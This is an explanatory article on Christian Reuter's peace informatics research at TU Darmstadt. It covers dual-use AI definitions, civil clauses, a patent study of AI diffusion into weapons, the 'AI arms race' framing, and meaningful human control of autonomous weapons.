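# Christian Reuter on dual-use AI, arms control and peace informatics

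## Reuter's career and the idea of peace informatics

Christian Reuter is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. He heads the research group Science and Technology for Peace and Security (PEASEC), which studies the role of information technology in wars and crises and in efforts to prevent them. Much of its work concerns artificial intelligence: civilian AI research that armed forces can use, human control of automated weapons, and the effect of AI on cyber weapons. Reuter and his co-authors call their field peace informatics, or IT peace research.

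Reuter came to peace informatics from business computing. According to Bagnoli (2017), in *New at the Department*, he studied information systems at the University of Siegen and at a business school in Dijon, worked as an IT consultant with companies such as SAP and Deutsche Telekom, and wrote a doctorate on technology that helps organisations work together in crisis management. He took up the Darmstadt chair in 2017. He has since earned a second doctorate, in security policy, from Radboud University Nijmegen, according to the author note at the bookseller preigu. His chair is in the computer science department, with a secondary affiliation in history and social sciences. In *Cyber War und Cyber Peace*, Reuter (2024) wrote that the team had more than 30 members.

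His early subject was crisis informatics, the study of how people and organisations use IT in emergencies. In a flood or a pandemic, people turn to social media for news, rumours spread when the authorities leave gaps, and a power or telephone failure makes everything worse. The same things happen in a war, where an opponent may be causing them on purpose. The research areas that Bagnoli listed in 2017 already cover both crises and war: conflicts and crises on social media, digital counter-terrorism, and the vulnerability of energy, food and mobile phone networks. In *Informatik für den Frieden*, Reuter, Franken and colleagues (2024) describe a later study, led by the doctoral researcher Jonas Franken, of how badly each state would suffer if its undersea internet cables failed. This study also applies to both, since a small island state is exposed to much the same degree whether an anchor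 or a saboteur cuts the cable. About 150 cable failures happen every year.

### What peace informatics covers

PEASEC's *Definition und ausgewählte Publikationen* defines peace informatics as dealing with the role of technical findings and developments from computer science in war and peace, armament and disarmament. Reuter's 2020 article *Towards IT Peace Research*, which PEASEC summarised in its *Beitrag zur Entwicklung der IT-Friedensforschung* (2020), divides the work into empirical research on how IT affects peace and security, and technical research that designs systems with those findings in mind.

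The definition of peace informatics builds on that of natural-science and technical peace research, an older field in which physicists, chemists and biologists study weapons in order to help limit them. In a 2020 article, Reuter and three co-authors, including the Dortmund physicist Jürgen Altmann, defined the older field as the study of what science and technology make possible in war and in peace, for arming as well as for disarming, and listed computer science among its contributing disciplines. By that definition, peace informatics is the computing branch of work Altmann and others had long been doing, but in practice its methods differ. Researchers in the older field analyse a weapon's properties, the dangers that follow from them, and ways to check that states keep to agreed limits. Reuter's group does some of this for software, but it also surveys and interviews people and builds tools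 for them, such as a browser plug-in that flags signs of fake news in tweets.

IT security is closer to peace informatics and easier to confuse with it. Suppose someone finds a flaw in a widely used program. A security engineer would try to get it fixed. A military cyber unit may prefer to keep it secret for use in an attack, which leaves everyone who runs the program exposed, including the unit's own country. Peace informatics covers that choice and its effect on other states. Soon after his appointment, Reuter gave a lecture on the same point, that peace and security seem to depend on each other but can easily get in each other's way. TU Darmstadt announced the lecture in *Computer science, peace and security* (2017).

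"Peace tech" is narrower in purpose than peace informatics. It covers digital tools for people who mediate, monitor ceasefires or run reconciliation projects. PeaceRep's *Digital transformation to end wars* (2026) presents the second edition of Christine Bell's book on the subject, which is about how digital change can support peace and transition processes. Peace informatics includes such tools. Laura Guntrum, Sofía Cerrillo and Reuter, for example, interviewed 17 members of Colombian peace organisations about their use of technology during the pandemic. But peace informatics also covers malware, autonomous weapons and arms races, which need not involve peacebuilders.

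### Security dilemma, arms control and verification

Most of the group's arguments about weapons rest on three ideas from peace and conflict research. In *Outlook*, Reuter, Aal and colleagues (2024) begin from the fact that no authority stands above states and guarantees their safety. Each state therefore keeps armed forces in case another attacks. Those forces can usually attack as well as defend, so the neighbours feel threatened and arm in turn, and the first state then has more to fear than before. This is the security dilemma, and it can arise even when no state wants a war. Rapid technical change makes it worse, because a state that waits may fall a generation behind.

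States use arms control to try to break the circle by agreement. They can cap the number of weapons or troops, abolish a type of weapon, or ban it before anyone has deployed it, which specialists call preventive arms control. The difficulty is that states may cheat. Reuter and colleagues describe state-sponsored hacking as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every state would be better off if all of them stopped, but a state that secretly continued while the others stopped would do even better. Each state knows that the others have this incentive, so none stops.

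Verification lets each party check whether the others comply, through practical means such as observing, counting and monitoring. This makes stopping reasonable, because a state risks less by keeping its promise if cheating is likely to be detected in time. Where verification is not feasible, states can begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling one another the size, budget and doctrine of their forces. These measures set no limits themselves, but they reduce the guesswork that worsens the security dilemma.

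To show why computing makes this scheme hard to apply, Reuter contrasts a rocket launch, which is visible on satellite images, with a hacker attack, which is not. When he gave the example in 2020, nobody had yet fully traced the December 2017 attack on the German government's network. He added that investigators often cannot even distinguish crime or espionage from an attempt to provoke a conflict.

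### Reuter's case for the field

That remark comes from *Computer science for peace* (2020), an interview with the journalist Jutta Witte in hoch3 FORSCHEN, where Reuter also makes his most direct case for the field. He first argues that it has been neglected. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists were already working on how to use nuclear power for energy supply while keeping it out of weapons production. German universities have since let this kind of research shrink, he says, while political science kept its peace researchers. By his count, the Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre in Hamburg and his own university were the only places in Germany still doing it permanently in 2020. Meanwhile, states were building up cyber forces, and disarmament treaties were ending.

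Reuter, as a professor, has an interest in saying that his field needs more professors, but an outside body had reached the same view. In 2019 the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises the federal and state governments, recommended that Germany strengthen scientific and technical peace research. The count of professors is now slightly out of date, since Darmstadt's physics department also has a group for natural-science peace research, led by Malte Göttsche. PEASEC's *Demokratie gestalten* lists the group as a partner in a 2026 event on security-relevant research.

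Reuter also argues that because computer scientists affect nearly every part of life, they should accept that their work can do damage and make decisions about misuse while they are still writing the software. He told hoch3 FORSCHEN that developers could rule out certain uses, or supply some modules only in encrypted form. In the same conversation, he conceded that software is relatively easy to change, and that whoever gets hold of it can adapt it to a purpose its makers never intended. Design alone seems unlikely to solve this problem, since someone with the source code and a motive can remove a restriction. His argument is therefore stronger for products that stay under their maker's control than for published research or open code.

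### The textbook

The main account of the field is *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, a textbook that Reuter edits, first published in 2019 and revised in 2024. It grew out of his earlier textbook on human-computer interaction in safety-critical settings. Peace studies and computer science each had established textbooks, but very little covered both, and students of the two subjects needed a book that either group could read. The plan for the first edition, in PEASEC's *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, also listed working scientists, IT developers and political advisers as intended readers.

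PEASEC (2024) counts 31 authors from 14 institutions in the second edition. Its 22 chapters fall into eight parts:

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| I. Introduction and fundamentals | Peace informatics; natural-science peace research |
| II. Cyber conflicts and war | Information warfare, espionage, darknets |
| III. Cyber peace | Dual-use IT; confidence building between cyber forces |
| IV. Cyber arms control | Arms control, verification, attribution of attacks |
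| V. Cyber infrastructures | Securing power, communication and other vital networks |
| VI. Artificial intelligence | AI in cyber weapons; unmanned weapon systems |
| VII. ICT in peace and conflict | Social media, activism, digital peacebuilding |
| VIII. Outlook | Teaching; future trends |

The part on AI is new, but its content is less so. Thomas Reinhold and Reuter based their chapter on AI and cyber weapons on one they had published in 2022. Niklas Schörnig of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt wrote the other chapter, on unmanned systems, a topic that the Darmstadt lecture course had placed under arms control when it followed the first edition. The regrouping puts two sides of AI next to each other. AI speeds up weapons and moves people from direct control towards oversight, but it might also help inspectors, who often have to search large amounts of data for a small piece of evidence.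 The outlook chapter describes the long-term results of using AI for inspections as questionable.

Reuter has taught from the book since the winter of 2018/2019, in a course open to computer scientists and to students of peace and conflict research. Between 50 and 150 students attend the lectures. *Teaching Peace Informatics* (Reuter, Riebe and colleagues, 2024) reviews the first four rounds of the course. The exercises involve no programming. Students might explain the militarisation of cyberspace with a real case, or compare a "walled fortress" with layered defence. They tend to pick questions close to their own training, so students from the two fields end up explaining things to each other. Computer science students often remarked that this was their first course without a "right or wrong". Some students wanted more technology and less society, while another asked for "less cyber".

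The teachers recommend a middle level of abstraction. Programmers get little from grand theories of international relations, and political scientists get little from deep technical detail, but both can understand a concept such as deterrence or attribution when it is worked through on an actual attack. In 87 questionnaires, students gave the lecture good marks, between 1.67 and 1.89 on a German scale where 1 is best. These marks measure how much they liked the course. The evaluation did not track whether any students later designed software differently, which is the more interesting question for Reuter's argument about responsibility.

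For the outlook chapter, Reuter asked the contributors where their topics would stand in 5 to 15 years. They admit that their forecasts will be faulty in many ways, and where the outcome depends on politics, they say what ought to happen instead. In their research agenda, computer scientists would follow what armed forces are developing, work out the dangers, test whether civilian security measures could extend to military systems, and design confidence-building measures and verifiable limits. The contributors also want developers to assess possible misuse during research and development, and they discuss "peace engineering", the use of science and engineering to promote peace.

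### Who writes what

Reuter's place in a paper's author list helps to show his role in the research. In its end-of-year letter, PEASEC (2024) reports more than 60 papers for that year, more than one person could research. Usually a doctoral or postdoctoral researcher is listed first and Reuter last, the place that computer scientists commonly give to the head of the group. Thea Riebe led much of the work on dual use and on human control of weapons in this way, and Reinhold led the work on cyber arms control. Stefka Schmid has led studies of AI policy, one of them without Reuter as an author.

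The textbook follows the same pattern. Reuter is an author of 11 of its 22 chapters. He is listed first on four, the two introductory chapters and the two at the end, and last on the other seven. The framing of the field is therefore largely his, while the detailed findings mostly belong to the co-authors listed before him.

### A discipline or a label?

When Reuter's 2020 article appeared, PEASEC asked whether IT peace research is part of computer science, part of peace and conflict research, or both. Another question is whether it is more than a name for work that others do anyway.

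Other researchers work on similar subjects. The Hamburg peace research institute IFSH has a research area for arms control and new technologies (IFSH, *Jahresbericht 2025*). *Computational Conflict Research* (2020) maps a field that applies computational social science to the dynamics of conflict. The annual report of four German peace research institutes covers how new technologies are changing warfare and arms control (Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, *Peace Report 2026 published*, 2026). Even friendly institutions use names other than peace informatics. Reuter, Riebe and Guntrum (2023) edited *Science Peace Security '23*, the proceedings of a conference on "technical peace and security research". Peace informatics also has no method of its own, since it takes interviews and content analyses from social science and protocols and prototypes from computer science.

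The better argument for peace informatics as a field is that some problems fall between its parent fields. Reinhold and colleagues designed a system that would let states find out which secret software flaws they all hold, without revealing the rest. Coming up with it required knowing both why governments hoard such flaws and what cryptography can hide. Reuter and colleagues complain that, before the field had a name, scholars treated digital conflict as a matter of either arms control or classifying attacks, and seldom as both. Defenders can also point to a chair, a textbook, a regular course and a conference series that had reached its third meeting by 2023. The third edition of *Handbuch Frieden*, a standard German handbook of peace research, has a chapter on technical peace research. This is weaker evidence, because institutions can form around a label.

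That is a good reason for the two sides to work together, but it does not show that they form a new discipline. Reuter does not seem to need them to. In the 2020 interview he said that his researchers must also win acceptance at the highest level in their own fields, so that others there can build on their results. On that view, computer scientists and peace researchers still judge the work by the standards of their own fields, and peace informatics is the name for their collaboration.

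## Dual-use AI: definitions, assessment and evidence

Nuclear technology is the usual example of dual use, since the same knowledge can be used to build power stations and bombs. The term is harder to apply to software, and researchers mean at least three things by it. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter compare these meanings in *Dual-Use Information Technology* (2024), a chapter of the group's textbook, which they reworked in 2026 as *Creative Uses of IT*.

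In its oldest sense, a dual-use technology is one that both civilians and armed forces can use. This suited nuclear technology, on which states had a monopoly. Biologists had a different problem, because terrorists might get hold of a dangerous method and even a laboratory accident could be a disaster. The World Health Organization therefore defines dual-use research by its effects, as research that should bring a clear benefit but could easily be misapplied to do harm. In 2010 the philosopher John Forge proposed a test based on weapons. An item whose main purpose is not weapons is dual use if there is a sufficiently high risk that people can design or produce a weapon with it, or a sufficiently great threat that they will put it into an improvised one.

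Suppose a university team trains an AI model to find people in video from rescue drones, so that fire brigades reach flood victims sooner. Whether a further use of the model makes it dual use depends on the definition:

| Further use of the model | Civilian and military | Beneficial and harmful | Forge's weapon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army medics look for their own wounded | Yes | No | No |
| Police follow peaceful demonstrators home | No | Yes | No |
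| A gang guides a drone that carries explosives | No | Yes | Yes |
| An army picks targets for its drones | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

The army's targeting is disputed because people must agree on what harm is before they can apply the WHO's definition. A soldier defending a town against an invasion would hardly call the targeting misuse. Forge's test can be applied without that agreement, but someone must still decide how much risk is "sufficiently high", and the test doesn't cover police surveillance.

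Riebe and colleagues conclude that a technology can count as dual use if it meets any of the three definitions. This makes the category very wide, and they cite an objection from Herbert Lin, who argued in 2016 that IT should not count as dual use in the way that physics, biology and chemistry do, because communication and information are general-purpose and not directly harmful in themselves. If almost every program qualifies, the label does little to identify the projects that need attention.

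The authors do not answer Lin directly. They point out that sabotaging vital infrastructure could kill many people, even though the US legal definition of weapons of mass destruction excludes cyber weapons. Their more useful advice is to look at what a particular item could contribute to a weapon system. By that test, IT in general is too broad to classify, but a model that finds people from the air is specific enough.

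In *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism and terrorist violence* (2025), Christian Büscher and Isabel Kusche credit Riebe and Reuter with extending dual use to information technology in 2019. They find the notion insufficient because it suggests that responsible developers can easily recognise how others might abuse their work. But inventive extremists may use a product that anyone can buy in ways its makers never considered. They would have assessors monitor new technologies for what they make possible for someone who wants to cause damage. Their method is limited because they have no access to extremists and must rely on experts to guess what extremists might think of.

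The 2026 version of the chapter contains no reply to this. Riebe and colleagues do recommend imagining how a technology might be used and letting the pessimistic scenario guide the decision, a rule they take from the philosopher Hans Jonas. The rule helps only with scenarios somebody has thought of.

### Why assess AI during research?

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on society. Much of it is advice to parliaments and the public, but it can also take place inside a project, while developers can still change the design. Riebe and colleagues argue for this early form because of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to change by the time they are clear. In its first month, the rescue team could easily limit its model to marking a rough area on a map, but it would have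 little idea who else might want the model. Five years later, when a dozen drone makers have built the model into their products, the team would know who wants it but could no longer withdraw it.

Governments mostly act late in the process, through export control. The main international scheme is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1995, a legally non-binding agreement through which states coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. The history of two kinds of software shows the arrangement's limits.

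- **Encryption.** After the Second World War, the United States restricted trade in encryption as a mainly military good. Then the web spread, civilian demand grew, and from 1992 US officials repeatedly loosened the rules and exempted mass-market products. Activists and developers also fought proposals to keep spare keys for law enforcement, and deliberately undermined the export rules. The EU's controls exempt software in the public domain, so they would probably not cover the rescue model if the team published it for anyone to download.
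- **Intrusion software.** These are tools for breaking into computers and extracting data. The Wassenaar states added them in 2013, but security companies complained that the vague wording could also hit the tools they use for defence. The states adjusted the rules by 2016 and made exceptions, for example for debuggers. Even so, according to Riebe and colleagues, the Turkish government used the German spyware FinFisher in 2016 and 2017 without Germany having approved the export.

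AI seems likely to have both problems, because civilian demand is enormous and a harmless model can look just like a dangerous one. When Riebe and colleagues wrote, the Wassenaar Arrangement did not yet cover AI. The EU had published its voluntary Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019. Under them, AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and meet seven requirements that include human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and transparency. The AI Act, on which EU legislators reached a deal in 2023, is binding and carries fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's global turnover.

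Riebe and colleagues want developers to assess risks repeatedly throughout a project and to match the response to what they find, from training and awareness to hard law. Software teams already build and test in short cycles, so they have regular opportunities for these checks. But the product changes while they assess it, and resistance to misuse is harder to measure than speed. Developers also have limited influence. Riebe and colleagues cite research by Jan Gogoll and co-authors, who found that most ethical questions are matters for lawmakers or business managers. Developers can still choose the model and the data, and Riebe and colleagues add that they can warn their managers and inform legislators.

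### Darmstadt's civil clause

By 2024, 76 German universities had a civil clause, a voluntary commitment to research for peaceful and civilian purposes. The idea spread with the peace movement of the 1980s, though TU Darmstadt had already committed itself to non-military research funding in 1973. It adopted its present clause in 2012 and, unlike many universities, added a procedure in 2014, in which researchers answer eight questions about their project. If a project raises concern, the ethics committee makes a recommendation to the university administration.

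Suppose the rescue-drone team applies, with money from a company that sells drones to fire brigades and to the army.

1. *Is it fundamental research?* No, the team is building something for use.
2. *Is the intent peaceful?* Yes, the team wants to save flood victims.
3. *Does it serve a civilian purpose?* Yes. The wording allows for the state's legitimate use of force, so police use might also pass.
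4. *If a military purpose is possible, does it go beyond protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defence?* The army could use the model for reconnaissance, which is intelligence, or for choosing targets, which may go further.
5. *Does the design keep such applications peaceful?* Partly. The model reports positions to a human operator and cannot steer the drone, but a buyer could change that.
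6. *Is the funder military, close to the military or a seller to it?* Yes.
7. *Could the team become dependent on the funder?* Yes, if the company pays most of the salaries.
8. *Could military secrecy delay or prevent publication?* The draft contract allows it, so the team asks the company to delete that clause.

The project would probably go to the committee because of its funder and contract, both of which the team can change. The fourth question is the hardest because the model performs the same task, finding a person on the ground, whether a medic or a gunner acts on the result. Whether its use counts as intelligence or attack therefore depends on what the army does afterwards.

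Critics have long argued that civil clauses restrict academic freedom and cost researchers funding. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they have also argued that the clauses make it harder to equip the armed forces, and some want to abolish them. Government advisers in Germany and at European level have questioned the separation of civilian and military research funding. Riebe and colleagues reply that civil clauses do not prevent all military-related research. In their view, the clauses prompt discussion, limit the influence of defence firms' money and restrict secrecy about results. They add that the clauses do not discredit the armed forces, which have a democratic mandate and need equipment, and that universities can reinterpret the clauses over time.

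This is a fair description of the questionnaire but fits the clause less well. The clause commits Darmstadt "exclusively" to peaceful goals and civilian purposes, and the same authors write that some universities use such clauses to prohibit military research entirely. If the clause mainly prompts discussion, it does little harm to the armed forces but also gives the public less assurance. The chapter doesn't report how many projects the committee has reviewed or changed, which would help to settle how strict the clause is.

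### Has civilian AI moved into weapons?

Both sides in that dispute assume that knowledge passes between civilian and military research. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) tried to measure how much AI knowledge does so. Many scholars expected AI to move easily from civilian companies to arms makers, whereas the internet began in defence research and spread to civilian use.

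The study used patent citations to trace this diffusion. A patent lists earlier inventions, so if a missile patent cited one on neural networks, knowledge had probably passed from AI to weapons. The study covered 5,365 patents from EU countries, taken from a European database and dated between January 2008 and June 2018, in one class for AI and two for weapons and ammunition. Only 724 of these cited other patents. They contained 2,438 citations, none of which linked the AI and weapons classes. AI patents cited other AI patents more often than patents in any other class, and weapons patents mostly cited other weapons patents.

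A company's AI patents may not show that it makes weapons, so the study also mapped which companies cited which in the German patents. It classed a company as a defence company if it was among the world's 100 largest arms sellers or if arms made up more than half its sales. It again found almost no diffusion. Most of the AI links were between civilian companies. In three, a civilian company cited a defence company, and in one, a defence company cited another (Airbus cited Lockheed Martin). Arms makers mostly cited each other or themselves, and Rheinmetall cited 231 of its own patents.

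Their chart of these links appears to include another 12, which they do not discuss, in which a defence company drew on a civilian company's AI patent. Twelve out of 109 AI links is not many, but it is four times the number in the other direction, and the scholars had predicted this flow from civilian to defence companies.

Because knowledge can also spread without patents, Schmid and colleagues then studied the Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute that works for both civilian clients and the armed forces. They searched 13 of its documents, including web pages, product flyers and scientific papers, for the values in the Trustworthy AI guidelines. Robustness and accuracy were more prominent in military projects, which makes sense when an error could lead soldiers to mistake civilians for combatants. Explainability was more prominent in civilian projects, perhaps because their users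 are more varied. Awareness of the surroundings was also more prominent in civilian projects, such as self-driving cars, which is more surprising because it is usually a military concern.

The authors admit that 13 documents are not representative, and the coding also has weaknesses. They cite a paper on automated driving as evidence of military interest in robustness, although their list classes it as civilian. They also count that paper's praise for the "expressiveness" of a planning method as a sign of explainability. In mathematics, an expressive method is one that can represent many different solutions, which has little to do with whether a person can understand it. The contrast between the sectors is plausible, but this is thin evidence for it. The authors' recommendation depends less on that contrast. They want the EU guidelines to take account of where people use a system, including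 military settings, and of companies that serve both markets.

### What patents miss

Schmid and colleagues go too far when they write that the missing citations contradict the idea that AI passes easily into the arms industry, because patents would miss most of the ways in which it could. Mathematical methods are not patentable unless they have a technical effect. Armed forces keep inventions secret, and a patent can be classified. A company may protect its software as a trade secret, or rent machine learning as an online service and develop nothing of its own. Schmid and colleagues list most of these gaps themselves and advise assessors to look at businesses and research institutes as well as patents.

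The choice of patent classes also matters because the weapons classes cover things like guns and ammunition, while armies also want AI to sort intelligence and plan operations. For example, an officer who runs drone footage through a commercial model doesn't produce a weapons patent or a citation.

According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports of AI in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine in 2025 led policymakers to look closely at decision support systems, which help with targeting, planning and intelligence. On the commercial side, the London think tank Chatham House (2026) counts a boom in dual-use and defence AI, the rise of "patriotic tech" and a growing interest in government contracts among the main trends of 2025 and early 2026. Its paper examines how military and dual-use spending could change the competition in AI.

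SIPRI's account covers military use but not who made the systems, while Chatham House's covers money and contracts more than the battlefield. Neither overturns a count of European patents that ended in 2018, but together they make it hard to believe that AI stays in the civilian sector. They also suggest that contracts and purchases would be better evidence than citations.

### Arms race or innovation race?

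If governments expect civilian AI to have military value, they may treat all AI research as a contest with their rivals. Politicians and journalists often call this an AI arms race. The political scientists Carlo Diehl and Daniel Lambach argued in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (2022) that the competition is not a classic arms race, although it is still described as one. In a larger study with Schmid and Reuter, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), they proposed the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead, meaning a competition over technological leadership in a networked world economy.

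*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) summarises the method and results in German. The team took four features from economics and international relations that would distinguish an arms race from an innovation race, then examined 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU.

- **Who gains.** In an arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss. Governments do write about talent and patents in this way, and about the advantage of being first, but they also promote common standards from which everyone could benefit. The EU leans towards cooperation and the United States towards leadership.
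- **Who competes.** States act as single units in an arms race. In the strategy papers they appear as organisers of networks. China links ministries, provinces and leading companies, the United States relies on the free market, and the EU stresses regulation and the contribution of "all actors".
- **Why they compete.** All three want economic growth and status as well as security.
- **What AI is.** It would have to be a weapon. One Chinese document does mention "killer bees", but governments more often describe AI as a key technology for the economy and society.

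PEASEC adds in its English summary that opportunities for cooperation across borders exist but are rarely used.

The documents show how governments wish to present the competition, which may differ from what they do. A government preparing for an arms race would have reasons not to announce it in a strategy paper. The documents cited in the German summary also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. According to the summary, one change since then is that the US government and industry have moved closer together under the second Trump administration.

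The label matters for policy because a government that believes it is in an arms race has a reason to put speed before safety and ethics, and less reason to hope for agreements, for example on autonomous weapons. Schmid and colleagues therefore advise politicians to drop the arms race metaphor and strengthen international standards and regulation. Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School, also warn that the idea could become self-fulfilling by narrowing the choices politicians think they have, Computer Weekly reported.

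None of this measures what the label has changed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* comes closer by tracing how technology companies have used the story of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The companies' use of the story shows that some people find the label worth paying to promote, though it does not prove that the story swayed politicians.

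The group's alternative term describes the strategy papers more accurately, but it still presents AI development as a geopolitical race. Schmid and colleagues write that talk of a race helps to turn innovation into a matter of power between states. Changing the term also does not remove the security dilemma. Because AI is dual use, a government cannot be sure that a rival's civilian lead will stay civilian, and China's policy of civil-military fusion, which deliberately joins the two sectors, gives other governments reason for doubt. Chatham House expects that the trends of 2025 and 2026 could tie AI even more closely to national security. If so, the competition may resemble an arms race more than it did when governments wrote those papers.

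## Human control of autonomous weapons and other automated systems

Before the textbook on peace and security, Reuter edited one in German called *Sicherheitskritische Mensch-Computer-Interaktion*, or safety-critical human-computer interaction. An interface is safety-critical if a mistake or delay in using it can kill people or do serious damage. Examples include the screen a dispatcher uses to send out ambulances and a control panel in a power station. The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety from accidents and security against attackers, so the subject fits crisis informatics as well as military technology.

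A machine's design often determines whether a person can intervene in time. Suppose a machine acts 10 seconds after it raises an alarm. A trained operator needs 4 seconds to notice the alarm, 6 to work out what it means and 2 to reach the stop button, so the machine acts two seconds before the operator can stop it. A designer could make the alarm easier to understand, or have the machine act only if the operator approves.

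Specialists in autonomous weapons distinguish three levels of human control. With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for approval before attacking. With a human "on the loop", it attacks unless someone stops it, and with a human "out of the loop", nobody can stop it once it is running.

### Meaningful human control and value sensitive design

Meaningful human control is the proposed requirement that people keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. The operator with the 12-second reaction time has only formal control. According to the campaign group Article 36, real control would require predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, time for a person to act, and someone accountable for the result.

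Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asked which of these and other values governments and campaigners attach to such weapons. They took their approach from value sensitive design, a method that identifies the values of those affected by a technology and builds them into its design. They carried out only the conceptual part of the method, which works out whose values are at stake and where they conflict, and not the empirical or technical parts.

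Its material came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts met under the treaty in April and August 2018 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Riebe and colleagues collected 43 documents from and around these meetings:

- 14 working papers and 10 country statements
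- 4 papers by non-governmental participants
- the summary report and 2 lists of participants
- 4 documents on the US position
- 8 newspaper articles and press releases, including interviews with robot makers and with whistleblowers from the US drone programme

They then did a discourse analysis, which treats wording as evidence of how people think about a subject. They marked passages with codes drawn from the documents and from earlier research, and counted the passages. They arranged six codes for the relationship between humans and weapons on a scale, and found 1,176 passages that fitted one of them.

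| How the passage presents the relationship | Share of codings |
|---|---|
| Technology has human-like features, such as intelligence or authority to decide | 19.1% |
| Technology is a driving force | 8.3% |
| Humans and technology interact on fairly equal terms | 23.3% |
| Humans stand above the machine | 24.8% |
| Humans control the machine | 21.3% |
| Humans have *meaningful* control | 3.2% |

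The last three rows, in which humans are above the machine, total about 49 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the two focused on the technology's power or agency. The term "meaningful human control" appeared in only 38 passages, which came from campaigners, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and states that wanted a ban, such as Pakistan and Brazil. Estonia denied that the idea reflected a new or emerging norm of international law. In a joint paper, Estonia and Finland argued that people need not exercise control at the moment of attack. On that view, an officer who limits a weapon beforehand to one area and one hour may have enough control.

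Riebe and colleagues conclude that the participants were "rather uninterested" in highlighting meaningful human control. The count supports this more strongly for the phrase than for the idea, because the researchers coded a passage as meaningful human control only where the text named the concept. They filed every other remark about control under "control", which was more than six times as common. The diplomatic term would also be unlikely to appear in an interview with the head of a robot company. The researchers chose the documents to reflect who dominated the debate, with extra material on the United States, so the shares describe this selection and not the opinions of the treaty's members. They say that the numbers only indicate relationships and that having several people code the same texts would make the findings more robust.

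### Why identifying a target is a critical function

Delegates could not agree on what autonomy is, but many wanted to focus on a weapon's "critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. A missile that steers itself around a hill has some autonomy, but whether it also chooses its target matters more. Of 168 passages on autonomy, 56 were about critical functions.

Identifying possible targets comes before choosing which to attack. Armed forces describe an attack as a cycle in which they find, fix, track, target and engage something, then assess the result. Suppose software labels three vehicles on a road as rocket launchers, but one is a school bus. An officer selects which target to attack first, but the error that kills the children happened earlier, when the software mislabelled the bus.

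Riebe and colleagues found that delegates sometimes treated identification as part of selection and sometimes as a separate, earlier step, usually without explaining how it works. If a future rule took "selection" to mean only the final choice from a list, a state could automate the making of the list and still say that a human selects every target.

### Which values the delegates named

Of the 23 values the study counted, time came first with 77 mentions, followed by predictability (74), reliability (70), productivity (64), accountability (58) and explainability (53). The possibility of intervention came up just over 20 times, which surprised the authors because a person who cannot intervene has little control. Time may not belong in first place, because its count also includes remarks on the pace of warfare and stock phrases such as "in the meantime".

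The authors also used text-mining software to find words that tend to occur together. Predictability tended to appear with reliability, human control and dignity, while precision tended to appear with efficiency, cost and the names of countries at war. The paper reports these links as percentages of occurrences, but they are probably correlations, because that is what the software's standard function for word associations calculates. The pattern is still informative, because precision and predictability are easy to confuse. A weapon that always lands within a metre of the spot it has calculated is precise, but it is not predictable if nobody could have foreseen which spot that would be.

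Ethics (395 codings) and law (349) were the most common frames for the debate, but delegates also argued from economics and military advantage. The authors see a conflict between military advantage and meaningful human control. Many armed forces want to link sensors, soldiers and weapons in a network that reacts faster than the enemy's, a doctrine called network-centric warfare. Meaningful human control requires that a person is in charge of the machine and has time to think, which slows the network.

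### What the authors recommend for design

Riebe and colleagues advise designers never to let a weapon fire automatically once it has identified a target. The operator should have to approve or reject each attack and be able to intervene afterwards. The interface should list the steps by which the system detected the target so the operator can check them. They also recommend that operators be trained and that developers test the software, document how they designed it, check its image recognition for biases and talk openly about its errors.

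These are sensible inferences from what the delegates said, but no operator tried such an interface in the study. A compulsory yes or no is also the recommendation most likely to fail because, as the United States pointed out in one of the 43 documents in 2018, an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still be "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the weapon recommends.

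Suppose an operator receives a strike recommendation every 90 seconds, each consisting of a cropped picture, the label "hostile vehicle" and a score of 92 per cent. After the first few hundred turn out to be right, the operator still formally approves every strike but hardly looks at the picture before pressing yes. Psychologists call this tendency to trust a machine's suggestions automation bias.

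More time would help only if commanders also cap the number of recommendations, since a longer deadline is useless when the next case is already waiting. The operator also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the label. That could be the uncropped video, which might show a playground beside the road, and a record of how often the software has been right in this terrain and weather. A score of 92 per cent in desert tests is weak evidence of how accurate the software will be in a snowy town.

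The operator must also be free to refuse. If superiors require a written explanation for each refusal but not for approvals, they make approval the easy choice, whatever the interface looks like. Someone must also be responsible for the result, but the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) would not place all of that responsibility on the operator. He argues that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the harm it does, and that designers and manufacturers share in the responsibility.

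The approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether a human operator has real control, because an operator who approves 40 correct recommendations has done the job well. A better check would be to include false recommendations in training, such as an ambulance labelled as a troop carrier, and count how many the operator rejects. If the operator rejects none, requiring human approval does not prevent errors and only provides someone to blame for them.

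### Objections to the demand for human control

Several states have complained that the term "meaningful human control" is too vague to put into a rule. Estonia said in 2018 that "control" and "judgment" are flexible words even with an adjective in front of them. Miller finds "meaningful" ambiguous. It could mean that the control is effective, so that the weapon does what its controller wants, or that the controller uses the weapon in a morally right way. A commander who orders a drone to bomb a market has full control in the first sense but not in the second.

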